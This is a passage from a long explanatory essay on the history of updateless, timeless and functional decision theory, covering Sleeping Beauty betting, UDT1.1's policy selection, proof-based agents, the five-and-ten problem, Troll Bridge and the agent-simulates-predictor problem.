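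His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands heads, they don't wake her again. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday too. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give tails a probability of 1/2, while "thirders" say 2/3, since two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

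Each time she wakes, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The highest price she will pay depends on her probability for tails and on whether she counts the other purchase that she would make on tails:

| | Counts only this purchase | Counts both purchases on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Tails has probability 1/2 | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Tails has probability 2/3 | £2/3 | £4/5 |

To make as much money as possible in total, Beauty would choose on Sunday to buy at any price below £2/3. At a price of £x, she would make 2 × (1 − x) on tails and lose x on heads, for an average of 1 − 3x/2. Two entries in the table match the £2/3 limit, and each allows for the extra awakening once. A Beauty who allows for it in both ways will pay up to 80p. At 75p she would buy each time she woke, although on Sunday she could have worked out that she would lose 12.5p on average. She makes the same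 mistake as the agent in the green room.

Armstrong's theory avoids the mistake by using the probabilities of an outsider, who has no awakening to update on, and by treating the copies' decisions as linked. A linking is a restriction on which combinations of choices can occur. It is "self-confirming" if the agents make it true by believing it. Two identical agents who believe they will choose alike will do so, but they will also choose alike if they believe they will choose differently, so only the first belief is self-confirming. An agent that follows the theory accepts any self-confirming linking with others who would also accept it, then maximises expected utility given that linking.

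In the green rooms, this means giving heads and tails 50% each and assuming that every copy in a green room answers alike. The bet is then worth −$20, so the agent refuses. The answer is the same whether the agent cares about the total or the average, because there are twenty copies whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Sleeping Beauty's price does depend on whether she cares about her total gain or her average gain per awakening. If she cares about the average, a coupon at £x is worth 1/2 − x, so she will pay only up to 50p. Armstrong thus turns part of the quarrel between halfers and thirders into a question about what Beauty values. Dai made a similar point in 2009, when he wrote that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones.

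Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT. He justifies it partly by a consistency principle, under which an agent can commit its future self to a decision unless that self has forgotten the commitment or wants something different. He also argues that probability is the wrong tool for these cases, because a Beauty who guesses "tails" every time is right in half of the experiments but at two thirds of the awakenings.

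The marble example suggests a milder conclusion. Each person in it knows who she is, and 90% is an ordinary probability that she could use to bet for herself. She makes a mistake only if she uses it to choose an answer for the whole group.

### Two numbered copies

The copies in green rooms all receive the same input, so a single output determines what they all do. Dai's *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, from February 2010, deals with copies that receive different inputs. Omega makes a copy of you, numbers the two of you 1 and 2, and tells each of you your number. Without communicating, each of you must choose A or B. You each get $10 if your choices differ and nothing if they match.

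Dai's original theory, which he now renamed UDT1, takes an input and looks for the best output for that input. Copy 1 compares what happens if S returns A on the input "1" with what happens if it returns B. The result depends on what S returns on the input "2", which copy 1 doesn't know. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose A or B, its two options have the same value. Copy 2 is in the same position. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

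Breaking ties at random would give them only a 50% chance of success. Dai had assumed that if S chose the best output for each input, those outputs would form the best overall policy, because S takes the correlations between its runs into account. The numbered copies appeared to be a counterexample.

His revised theory, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. It goes through every function from inputs to outputs that S might implement, works out the consequences of each, and picks the best. Only then does it look up what that function gives for the input it received. In other words, it chooses a policy. Here there are four:

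| Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

The tie is now between two policies that both succeed. The calculation doesn't depend on a copy's number, so both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way. If they pick whichever of the two comes first in the table, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. One LessWrong commenter said that, on this view, an agent learns from an observation which part of a shared strategy it is responsible for.

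Besides breaking ties, the revision can keep copies from settling on a worse combination of choices. Suppose that the copies get $10 each if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, but only $6 each if they do the reverse. If each expects the reverse, neither can do better by changing its own choice, because their choices would then match and they would get nothing. Game theorists call such a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium. A UDT1 agent that began with these expectations would get $12 in total, whereas a UDT1.1 agent gets $20 because it compares the policies directly.

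### McAllister's notation

In 2011 McAllister set out the two theories side by side. With M as the agent's mathematical intuition, as before, a UDT1 algorithm that receives X returns the Y with the highest value of:

EU_X(Y) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

For UDT1.1, he adds a set I of the input-output functions that the algorithm might be implementing. The intuition now takes such a function, f, in place of a single input and output. The algorithm finds the function f* with the highest value of:

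EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

On receiving X, it returns f*(X). It needs to do the maximisation only once, provided that it remembers f*.

Dai's example has one world program, which runs the algorithm on 1 and on 2. We can name its four possible histories AA, AB, BA and BB after the choices of copy 1 and copy 2, in that order. U is 20 for AB and BA, and 0 for the other two. Under UDT1, copy 1 calculates:

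- EU_1(A) = M(1, A, AB) × 20
- EU_1(B) = M(1, B, BA) × 20

If M rules out histories in which copy 1 doesn't choose A, the formalism requires M(1, A, AA) and M(1, A, AB) to add up to one, but it doesn't specify how to divide the probability between them. If every such division is even, all the options are worth 10, and the copies may fail to coordinate.

Under UDT1.1, each f fixes the history completely, so M no longer involves any guesswork. If f gives A for 1 and B for 2, then M(f, AB) = 1 and EU(f) = 20. The other three values follow in the same way and match the payments in the table.

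McAllister himself pointed out on LessWrong that a UDT1 agent can also succeed if it has the right M. Let M(1, A, AB), M(1, B, BB), M(2, A, AA) and M(2, B, AB) all equal one. Then copy 1 expects 20 from A and 0 from B, and copy 2 expects 0 from A and 20 from B, so they choose differently. Another commenter called this cheating, because the assumption that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B is built into M. McAllister replied that he was only proving that such an agent exists, and that Dai hadn't explained where M comes from either.

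He was right that UDT1 doesn't have to fail here. But it succeeds only if its intuition happens to contain the solution, whereas a UDT1.1 agent can work out the solution from the payments.

An agent that chooses a whole policy may have too many policies to check one at a time. With two possible outputs and a ten-bit input, it has 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1024 policies, which is more than 10^308. Dai also offered his fix only for agents with the same source code and preferences. Copies that want different things may disagree about which policy is best, and they would need some way to bargain.

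### Not updating and choosing a policy

Because UDT1.1 compares policies before it looks at its input, people often treat not updating and choosing a policy as one idea. They are separate, and each of the two examples tests only one of them:

| | Chooses an output for the input received | Chooses a whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Updates first | Accepts the green-room bet; may fail with numbered copies | Accepts the green-room bet; succeeds with numbered copies |
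| Does not update | Refuses the green-room bet; may fail with numbered copies (UDT1) | Refuses the green-room bet; succeeds with numbered copies (UDT1.1) |

In the green rooms, only the output for "green" matters, so choosing a whole policy adds nothing. An agent that has already updated to 90% will still value the policy "accept if green" at $5.60 and adopt it. With the numbered copies, updating does no harm. Both copies are certain to exist, so learning that it is number 1 doesn't change an agent's ranking of the four policies.

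TDT, which belongs in the top left corner, would therefore need two different repairs. For the numbered copies, it would need a different node in its causal graph. TDT treats S on the input "1" and S on the input "2" as separate computations, each with its own output node. When copy 1 sets its node, the other node doesn't change, so the agent has the same difficulty as UDT1. TDT could instead set a single node for the whole function from inputs to outputs, with arrows to both copies' choices, while still updating on its observations.

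To handle the green rooms, TDT would have to stop updating on the colour of the room, as in Yudkowsky's combination of TDT and UDT, or divide responsibility as Bostrom suggested. Bostrom's method would be the smaller change, but it doesn't help with counterfactual mugging. Once the agent has ruled out heads, the $10,000 no longer counts in its calculation, however responsibility is divided.

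## How to say what depends on an output: graphs, proofs and conditional probabilities, 2009 to 2019

Every calculation so far has relied on a claim about what else would be true if the agent's output were different. In the box problems the claim seems obvious because the Predictor is assumed to be accurate. A real agent isn't given such an assumption, so TDT and UDT both need a general way to work out these claims. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) single out two recent insights. One is the choice of a whole policy, and the other is the logical counterfactual, which supposes that a computation returns an output it may not in fact return.

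A computation has only one output, so all but one of these suppositions are contradictory, as Yudkowsky had admitted. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a similar difficulty about any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The agent will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means to choose an action that is better than the others.

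Yet people often reason about impossibilities. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, which says roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think this is false, but we can still describe how the internet's cryptography would fail if it were true, and the description would seem just as good after somebody had disproved P = NP. An agent might work out what would follow from such a supposition with a graph, proofs, or conditional probabilities.

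### Drescher's objection to the graph

In TDT's graphs, an arrow runs from the agent's output to whatever depends on it. Gary Drescher asked Yudkowsky what "depends on" means when both things are computations. Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on the agent's computation C if supposing different outputs for C lets us infer new facts about D's output, given the mathematics we already know. Drescher published a counterexample in February 2010, in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*.

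His case is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The Predictor has two modules:

- D simulates the agent perfectly, and returns "true" if the agent would take only box B on seeing that it is full.
- E returns "true" if a certain very distant digit of pi is zero. The agent knows which digit it is but can't calculate it, so it gives "true" a probability of 10%.

The Predictor fills box B if exactly one of the modules returns "true".

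Suppose the agent sees a million dollars in box B. It can infer that exactly one module returned "true". If it takes only box B, D returned "true", so the digit isn't zero. If it takes both boxes, D returned "false", so the digit is zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit of pi therefore depends on the agent's output, and a TDT agent that badly wants the digit to be zero will take both boxes, even though nobody can choose a digit of pi.

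To show that this is a mistake, Drescher imagines a large number of players, each with a different digit. The digit is zero for about 10% of the one-boxers and about the same share of the two-boxers. Box B is full for 90% of the one-boxers and only 10% of the two-boxers. A reader objected that every two-boxer who sees the million also has a zero digit, so a player who sees it can join this lucky group by taking both boxes. Drescher replied that if the player had been a two-boxer, the box would probably have been empty.

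The agent goes wrong by reasoning from its output to the box, and then from the box to the digit. In a causal graph, changing a variable affects only its descendants, and the digit is not a descendant of the box. Logical inference has no such restriction. Yudkowsky observed in the same discussion that "if not A, then B", "if not B, then A" and "A or B" are logically equivalent, so none of them determines which way an arrow should point.

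Yudkowsky suggested two repairs. One was to build a graph of mathematics itself, showing which mathematical facts make others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat knowledge from observation differently from knowledge from mathematical reasoning. The agent knows only from seeing the box that exactly one module returned "true". The graph should therefore have a node for the physical box, with arrows from D and E. Changing the agent's output then changes D and the contents of the box, but not the digit. Yudkowsky admitted that this looked somewhat ad hoc, and hoped it was a special case of something more elegant.

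Drescher doubted both repairs. He didn't see what would stop the arrows in a graph of mathematics from forming cycles. He also questioned the line between observation and mathematical reasoning. Someone who reads on an automatic theorem prover's screen that a conjecture is true has learned a mathematical fact by observation. The Predictor could likewise tell an agent whose eyes are shut that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe imply a full box. That implication is also a mathematical fact, and the agent could infer the digit from it.

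Drescher then asked why TDT needed a graph at all. He argued that with a general method for working out mathematical counterfactuals, an agent could ask directly what would follow from taking one box. Dai agreed, and later said he still didn't understand why TDT needed anything beyond the mathematical intuition in his own theory.

### Does the world program assume the answer?

Dai showed how UDT would deal with Drescher's case. In his world program, a zero digit is worth $1 billion to the agent. The agent takes both boxes if box B is empty, so only its output for a full box remains to be settled:

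| Output when box B is full | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000 + $1 billion | $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 + $1 billion | $1,000 | $100,101,000 |

The billion adds $100 million to both averages, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent takes only box B. Dai explained that a UDT agent doesn't look at its input while it works out what depends on its output. It never uses the fact that box B is full, so it can't infer anything about the digit from its output. Only an agent that both updates and relies on logical inference can make the mistake in Drescher's case, so giving up updating is enough to prevent it.

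Drescher thought this was the right answer, but worried that Dai had assumed it in writing the program, which calls S once for the forecast and again for the choice. Drescher rewrote the program so that the Predictor examines a constant, S1, that happens to be identical to S. Both programs give the same payoff for whatever S actually returns. They differ only in what would have happened if S had returned something else. In the rewritten program, the forecast would have stayed the same, as a causal theorist would say, so the agent takes both boxes. Drescher wanted the theory to explain why Dai's program is the correct description of the problem.

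Dai answered that an AI would consider every possible world program and use its memories and perceptions to find out which ones it was in. In the puzzles, we assume that Omega has already given the AI good evidence about the problem's structure. This doesn't fully answer Drescher, because his two programs run identically, so the AI couldn't tell from anything it observed which of them is its world.

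### An agent that searches for proofs

In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, proposed that an agent treat a payoff as following from an output if it can prove that it does. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a deterministic world in which a program, world(), calls another program, agent(), and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It then returns the A from the proved statement with the largest U.

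Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a program much like Dai's, in which 1 stands for taking only box B and 2 for taking both. The agent can prove, without needing to read its own code, that world() returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1 and 1,000 if agent() returns 2, so it returns 1.

This agent doesn't need a graph, or to find where its own code occurs in the world program. If the Predictor runs a differently written program, the agent needs only a proof that the two programs return the same output. This partly answers Drescher, because proving that S1 matches S restores the link that his rewritten program left out.

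The agent returns 1, so "agent() returns 2" is false, and in ordinary logic a conditional with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then". "If agent() returns 2, then world() returns a trillion" is therefore true, but this doesn't mislead the agent, because it can't prove the statement if arithmetic is consistent. If it did, a trillion would be the largest utility it had found, so it would return 2. World() would then return 1,000, contradicting what the agent had proved, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

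The agent can't use this argument to work out its choice before making it, because the argument assumes that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a LessWrong post from September 2010, points out that the options the agent won't take therefore look to it like consistent descriptions of possible worlds, even though they aren't.

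Slepnev said that his method covers only an agent's suppositions about itself. If agent A used it to reason about agent B, he wrote, "it will fail miserably".

### The five-and-ten problem

Slepnev's agent keeps the largest value it finds for any action. A proof-searching agent with a slightly different rule can fail at a trivial problem. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

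Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent can read its own code and reason as follows:

1. Suppose I find a proof of P.
2. P gives the $5 a higher value, so I take the $5.
3. I get $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. I don't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false condition, which makes it true as well.
5. So if I can find a proof of P, then P is true.

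The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The agent has just proved a statement of that form. Given enough time to search, it finds a proof of P, so it takes the $5.

People call a proof like this "spurious", although it contains no error. P is true, but only because the agent acted on it. Slepnev's agent takes the $10 in this case, because it soon proves that taking the $10 yields $10 and, as long as arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that taking the $5 yields more. The agent can still choose badly if the proof of an option's true value is too long for it to find.

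The usual repair is the "chicken rule", also known as playing chicken with the universe. If the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose again that the agent has proved P. It can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10. Since it can't get both $0 and $10, it can prove that it doesn't take the $10, and the chicken rule then makes it take the $10. Step 2 no longer follows, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

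An agent that follows the rule can never prove in advance that it will refrain from an action, as long as its logic is consistent. If its logic is inconsistent, the rule could make it do something terrible for no reason. An agent with limited time must also search further for proofs about its own actions than for proofs about payoffs, or it might act on a spurious proof before the rule applied. And the rule doesn't help when the agent reasons about somebody else, whose actions it may be able to predict with certainty.

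### How Soares and Fallenstein judge graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein compare a graphical and a proof-based version of UDT. They use that name for any theory that varies the logical output of the agent's algorithm, an idea they credit to both Dai and Yudkowsky. Their graphical version therefore closely resembles TDT without the rule about updating.

They make two main objections to the graph. Nobody has said how to construct it from a description of the world. To do so, an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in a physical process, even if an opponent ran it in another programming language or in disguised form. Recognising exact copies wouldn't be enough either. They imagine a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector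 gets 3 and the other player nothing. The agent should then calculate:

- Cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.
- Defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

To reach these figures, the graph must show the opponent's move as depending partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance.

Soares and Fallenstein's other objection is that, even with the graph, the agent has to know how changing the node for its own output changes the nodes for other algorithms. Some of these algorithms never refer to the agent's and are correlated with it only because they rely on a rough model of how it behaves. They conclude, as Drescher did, that anyone who could work out these changes in general would no longer need the graph, because the same method would work directly on the world, which is itself an algorithm that contains the agent.

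Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based version works down from the best possible outcome until it finds one that some action provably leads to, and takes that action. Against an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either action earns 3, then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, so it cooperates. No real computer could run this algorithm, because it has to determine whether a proof of any length exists. They accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to write a practical program.

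They worry more about uncertainty. When the opponent matches the agent 80% of the time, no outcome is certain, so their algorithm can't prove which outcome either action leads to. It then returns the action that comes first alphabetically. Here that is "C" for cooperate, the better action, but relabelling the actions would make the agent defect.

The proof-based version can also go wrong about other agents. Suppose an agent always picks "Low", which is worth 1, although "Med" is worth 2 and "High" is worth 3. If we use the algorithm to find the best choice for this agent, it can prove that the agent doesn't pick "Med". It can therefore prove that picking "Med" would yield 3, and if it considers "Med" before "High", it returns "Med". This can't happen when the algorithm evaluates its own options. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it could also prove that this action yields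 the best outcome. It would then return either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that provably yields the best outcome too. If arithmetic is consistent, it must return the other action, which is just as good.

Soares and Fallenstein find the errors about other agents troubling. They doubt that logical implication is the right way to represent this kind of supposition, and they aren't sure that a satisfactory general method exists. The proof-based version still has an advantage over the graph because it is a complete definition that people can examine for faults. Its main weakness for comparing TDT and UDT is that proofs about payoffs can't represent a Predictor who is right only 99% of the time, which most of the earlier cases allow for.

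### Conditional probabilities over mathematical statements

On Dai's evidential reading of UDT, the agent treats "S returns y on the input x" as an uncertain mathematical statement and conditions on it. This allows for fallible Predictors and avoids having to choose the direction of arrows in a graph, but the agent needs suitable probabilities for mathematical statements.

These probabilities have to respect connections between statements whose truth the agent doesn't yet know. In Yudkowsky's example, mathematicians considered it an important discovery that Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the Taniyama conjecture, even though they didn't yet know whether the conjecture was true. The theorem also follows from 2 = 1, which is equally valid in formal logic but of no interest to anyone. A theory of logical uncertainty has to distinguish between these two implications.

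The agent must also give every option a probability above zero, or the conditional probabilities are undefined. An agent that can prove things about its own code may become certain of its choice too early, so it needs something like the chicken rule, under which it takes any action whose probability has fallen to zero.

Even then, accurate probabilities may not be enough. A reader of Slepnev's post imagined a world that returns 1,000 if agent() returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent's probability function assigns 99% to both "if agent() returns 1, world() returns 1" and "if agent() returns 2, world() returns 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because its condition is false. The function has made no error that anyone could penalise, yet the agent gets 995 less than it would have by returning 1. Slepnev agreed that a mathematical intuition could be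 completely truthful and "evil" at the same time. Drescher similarly suspected that an agent could satisfy a later proposal for assigning coherent probabilities to mathematical statements and still get into trouble, in which case UDT would need a further condition.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's Troll Bridge, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat as a story, shows what can happen to an agent that conditions on its own output. The agent gets 10 if it safely crosses a bridge guarded by a troll, and 0 if it wades through the stream instead. The troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

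In the version with probabilities, the agent is certain of anything it can prove. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and wades if it gives wading a probability of zero. Otherwise it chooses the option with the higher expected utility, and wades if they are equal. The "bad reason" is the chicken rule, which should make the agent cross only if its logic is inconsistent.

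Let L be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The agent reasons:

1. Suppose I can prove L.
2. Then I'm certain that crossing is worse than wading, so I wouldn't cross for the sake of expected utility.
3. So if I cross, I'm following the chicken rule.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if I can prove L, then L is true.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove L, so it never crosses. It would have been safe if it had ignored the argument and crossed because it expected to gain.

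Some caution would be reasonable, because an agent can't be sure that its own logic is consistent. If it thought there was a 0.1% chance of inconsistency, crossing would be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. But the agent in Troll Bridge is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it would refuse even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. A purely proof-based agent also refuses, but its refusal is more excusable because it can act only on what it can prove, whereas probabilities were supposed to allow an agent to take small risks.

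Troll Bridge resembles the chewing-gum problem, with an inconsistency in the agent's logic in place of the gene. The inconsistency would make the agent more likely to cross and would also make crossing disastrous. Dai's agent avoids the usual mistake about gum because its output is the same mathematical fact whether or not it carries the gene. That defence fails in Troll Bridge because the inconsistency would be in the logic that determines the output.

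One reader found the agent's reasoning sane, because an agent had better not cross if crossing would show that its logic is broken. Demski compares this to a chess player who considers an unusual move and thinks, "I'd have to be mad to play that, so I'd lose the rest of the game." A player who reasons like this can't find out whether the move is good. She has to work out its consequences before deciding whether it would be mad to play it.

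Experience doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random to see what happens, and the troll also punishes random crossings. The agent might cross safely, and for good reasons, for a long time, then discover the proof and stop.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier and more abstract version. One action yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action yields 5. The post responds to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof lengths could help identify what would really follow from an action. In its example, proof length points to a consequence that, intuitively, would not follow.

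Demski has since proposed a way to avoid this result in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He argues that the value an agent expects if it were to take an action should equal the value it expects on learning that it takes the action. If the two differ, somebody can offer the agent a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. This supports the evidential reading. But he thinks the agent shouldn't calculate one value from the other, so that they can differ in the imagined situation where it has proved L. The agent could then still expect 10 from crossing, so step 2 would fail, and the proof with it. He had not yet constructed a theory with these properties.

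An agent that keeps the two kinds of expectation separate from the start, as causal theories do, has less trouble with Troll Bridge. In 2009, Yudkowsky objected to Dai that an agent must be allowed fewer inferences when it supposes an output than when it learns it. Troll Bridge is good evidence for his claim, although it doesn't show which inferences to leave out.

### How far does dependence reach?

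Exact copies and accurate Predictors are easy cases, but it is much less clear what an agent should think about others who merely happen to agree with it. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky supposes that Omega tells you that you and Agent X make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and Omega noticed the match after running both of you. Yudkowsky would defect, since cooperating would not change what is on the paper.

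Another participant argued that only mutual cooperation and mutual defection were left as outcomes, so you should cooperate whatever the reason for the match. Someone else compared the situation to hearing that your answer will match a certain digit of pi, which doesn't let you choose the digit. Yudkowsky suggested testing whether anyone could discover the correlation without running your computation to the end. A correlation passes this test if comparing the two programs shows that they must agree, but not if the only way to find it is to run both and compare the results.

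In 2009 Yudkowsky and Dai had already disagreed about a harder case, where separate designers reason in similar ways. It arises from Dai's tournament for AIs, described earlier, in which a causal entry scores 6 against TDT players and a TDT entry only 5. (Mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 to the other player's 0.)

Yudkowsky at first said that a TDT agent should never want to turn itself into a causal agent, because any reason to do so would be a reason simply to defect. But in this tournament, the two choices affect the other agents differently. If the agent defects while still using TDT, the others running the same computation defect too, and everyone gets 1. If it first becomes a causal agent, the others can't tell it from one that was causal all along, so they keep cooperating.

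We can extend the example by giving every player its own designer. Suppose that a proportion p of the entries are causal agents, that the rest run TDT, and that players can't tell which kind they are facing. The TDT players expect 5 × (1 − p) from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate as long as p is below 80%. The average scores are then:

- A TDT entry: 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 5p.
- A causal entry: 6 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 6 − 5p.

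A designer therefore gains 1 by submitting a causal agent, until there are so many causal agents that the TDT players start to defect and everyone gets 1. The designers are themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. If their decisions depend on one another, they should all submit TDT agents and get 5; otherwise, each should submit a causal agent.

Yudkowsky counted the similarity between the designers' reasoning as logical dependence. On this view, people who think through the same problem in the same way are linked much as the two calculators are, even though they didn't copy each other. Dai doubted that separate designers were linked in this way.

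The calculators are a weaker precedent here than they may seem. Any sound method of multiplying finds the one correct answer, but the best AI to submit depends on what the other designers will do, so there may be no single answer for them all to find. Two people can also follow the same argument nearly to the end and then reach different conclusions because one sees a chance to exploit the other.

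A partial link between the two choices could be enough to make cooperating better. In a single game with Dai's payoffs, suppose the other designer's choice would match yours with probability q whichever choice you made. Cooperating is worth 5q and defecting is worth q + 6 × (1 − q) = 6 − 5q, so cooperating is better if q is above 60%. But you can't estimate q just from how often people agree, because two people who would defect no matter what also agree every time, as do Agent X and anyone who defects against it.

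A proof-searching agent would find no proof connecting the human designers' brains, so it would see no dependence. A graph would show whatever link its author had drawn. Conditional probabilities could represent a partial link, but only if the agent already had a good way to judge its strength. UDT therefore has no settled answer for games between agents that are similar but not identical.

### When the agent can simulate the Predictor

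Dependence can also disappear because an agent knows too much. In April 2010 Drescher proposed the "agent simulates predictor" problem, which *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies* describes as a case where agents with a lot of computing power can do worse than others.

In this version of Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes, the agent has far more computing power than the Predictor, and it knows the Predictor's program and everything the Predictor knew. The Predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about the agent's code in general terms. The agent can simulate the Predictor step by step and learn its forecast.

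Suppose a UDT agent does this. Once it has calculated the forecast, it knows the forecast as a mathematical fact and gives it the same probability, 100%, for each of its own possible outputs. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, so the agent takes both. The Predictor can work this out without a simulation, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't calculate the forecast would still treat the forecast as depending on its own output, so it would take only box B, and a Predictor that foresaw this would give it the million.

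A causal theorist would say that the powerful agent has chosen correctly. Supporters of UDT can't easily agree, because the Predictor still responds to the agent's choice, as it does in the ordinary version where they recommend one-boxing. Declining to update doesn't help. When the boxes are transparent, a UDT agent leaves box A behind because it doesn't condition on seeing the money. Here it gets the same information by calculation, and Dai's theory doesn't restrict what the agent may calculate before it compares its outputs.

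TDT has the same weakness if we use the definition of dependence that Drescher criticised. Under that definition, the facts that depend on an agent's output are the new facts it could infer from that output, given the mathematics it already knows. Once the agent has calculated the forecast, it can infer nothing new about the forecast from its output, so the graph no longer has an arrow from the output to the forecast.

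The agent could avoid the loss by choosing its policy before it simulates the Predictor. But it would then need a rule for deciding which of its own calculations to ignore.

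## Functional decision theory and the philosophers' objections, 2014 to 2026

In a 2014 thesis at Arizona State University, Daniel Hintze compared TDT and UDT by writing both in the same notation. He assumed a general method for working out what depends on an agent's output, although nobody had one.

### Hintze's formulas

Lightly tidied, the two formulas are:

- TDT(s) = the action a that maximises: sum over outcomes O of U(O) × P(TDT(s) := a □→ O | s)
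- UDT(s) = the function f that maximises: sum over outcomes O of U(O) × P(UDT := f □→ O)

Here s stands for "sense data", the observation written as x elsewhere. The sign := means supposing that the algorithm on its left has the output on its right, and □→ again means "if this were so, that would follow". Each f assigns an action to every possible s, so after choosing an f, a UDT agent still has to look up the action it assigns to the s the agent received.

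The formulas differ in two places. TDT's formula ends with "| s", which means the agent conditions on its observation. UDT's formula omits this, so the two theories disagree about counterfactual mugging. A TDT agent also searches over actions, while a UDT agent searches over functions, as in UDT1.1, which can make them disagree about the numbered copies.

Neither formula includes a causal graph. The symbol □→ could stand for setting a node or for Dai's conditional probabilities, so Hintze's notation leaves out the theories' other disagreement, which is about causality. The notation also fits Yudkowsky's description of TDT better than the later formula P(o | x, do(output = a)), because it lets the agent suppose that a different output would have led to a different s.

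### A theory that sets the output but doesn't update

Yudkowsky and Soares merged most of TDT and UDT in functional decision theory (FDT), which they published in 2017 as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. In the notation used earlier, the formula is:

Choose the a that maximises: sum over outcomes o of P(o | do(FDT(x) = a)) × U(o)

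FDT(x) is a node for what the agent's decision function returns on the observation x. The node's full name also includes the agent's probabilities and graph, which are inputs to the function too. The agent intervenes on this node without conditioning on x. If it observes y instead, it intervenes on FDT(y) with the same probabilities.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the graph has one node for the output on seeing a full box B and another for the output on seeing an empty one. The forecast depends on the "full" node and determines which of the two nodes controls the agent's act. Suppose the agent sees a full box, and let q be its probability that it would take both boxes if box B were empty. With a Predictor who is right 99% of the time, it calculates:

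- Leaving box A: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q.
- Taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

It leaves box A whatever q is. If q is 1, these are the same figures as in the earlier comparison of whole policies.

FDT therefore keeps TDT's intervention on the output but drops its conditioning on the observation. Yudkowsky had described much the same combination of TDT and UDT in August 2009. In counterfactual mugging, an FDT agent that has seen tails still gives heads and tails equal weight, so it pays. FDT's formula chooses an action. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a policy, but they set it aside because, as far as they could tell, the difference matters only when several agents are involved. That version differs from UDT1.1 only in its use of a graph.

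FDT also covers agents that can't observe their own preferences, which Yudkowsky's formulation of TDT did not. In a smoking version of the chewing-gum problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people enjoy smoking, and the agent can't tell whether it has the lesion or whether it enjoys smoking. The agent's graph has two output nodes, one for the decision function of an agent with the lesion and one for the decision function of an agent without it. The lesion determines which output controls the act, but neither output affects the lesion. If the lesion has probability p, and smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion, an agent with the lesion calculates that smoking is better by $1,000 × p, and smokes.

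### Why the theory isn't called UDT

Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. Soares later explained that this was partly because Dai didn't endorse using something like a causal graph to reason about impossible outputs, and that the paper avoided the name UDT for the same reason. As Soares understood it, Dai wanted a theory that conditions on the output, using probabilities for mathematical statements. Soares had tried to make the paper's definition general enough to allow this, although he admitted the emphasis was elsewhere.

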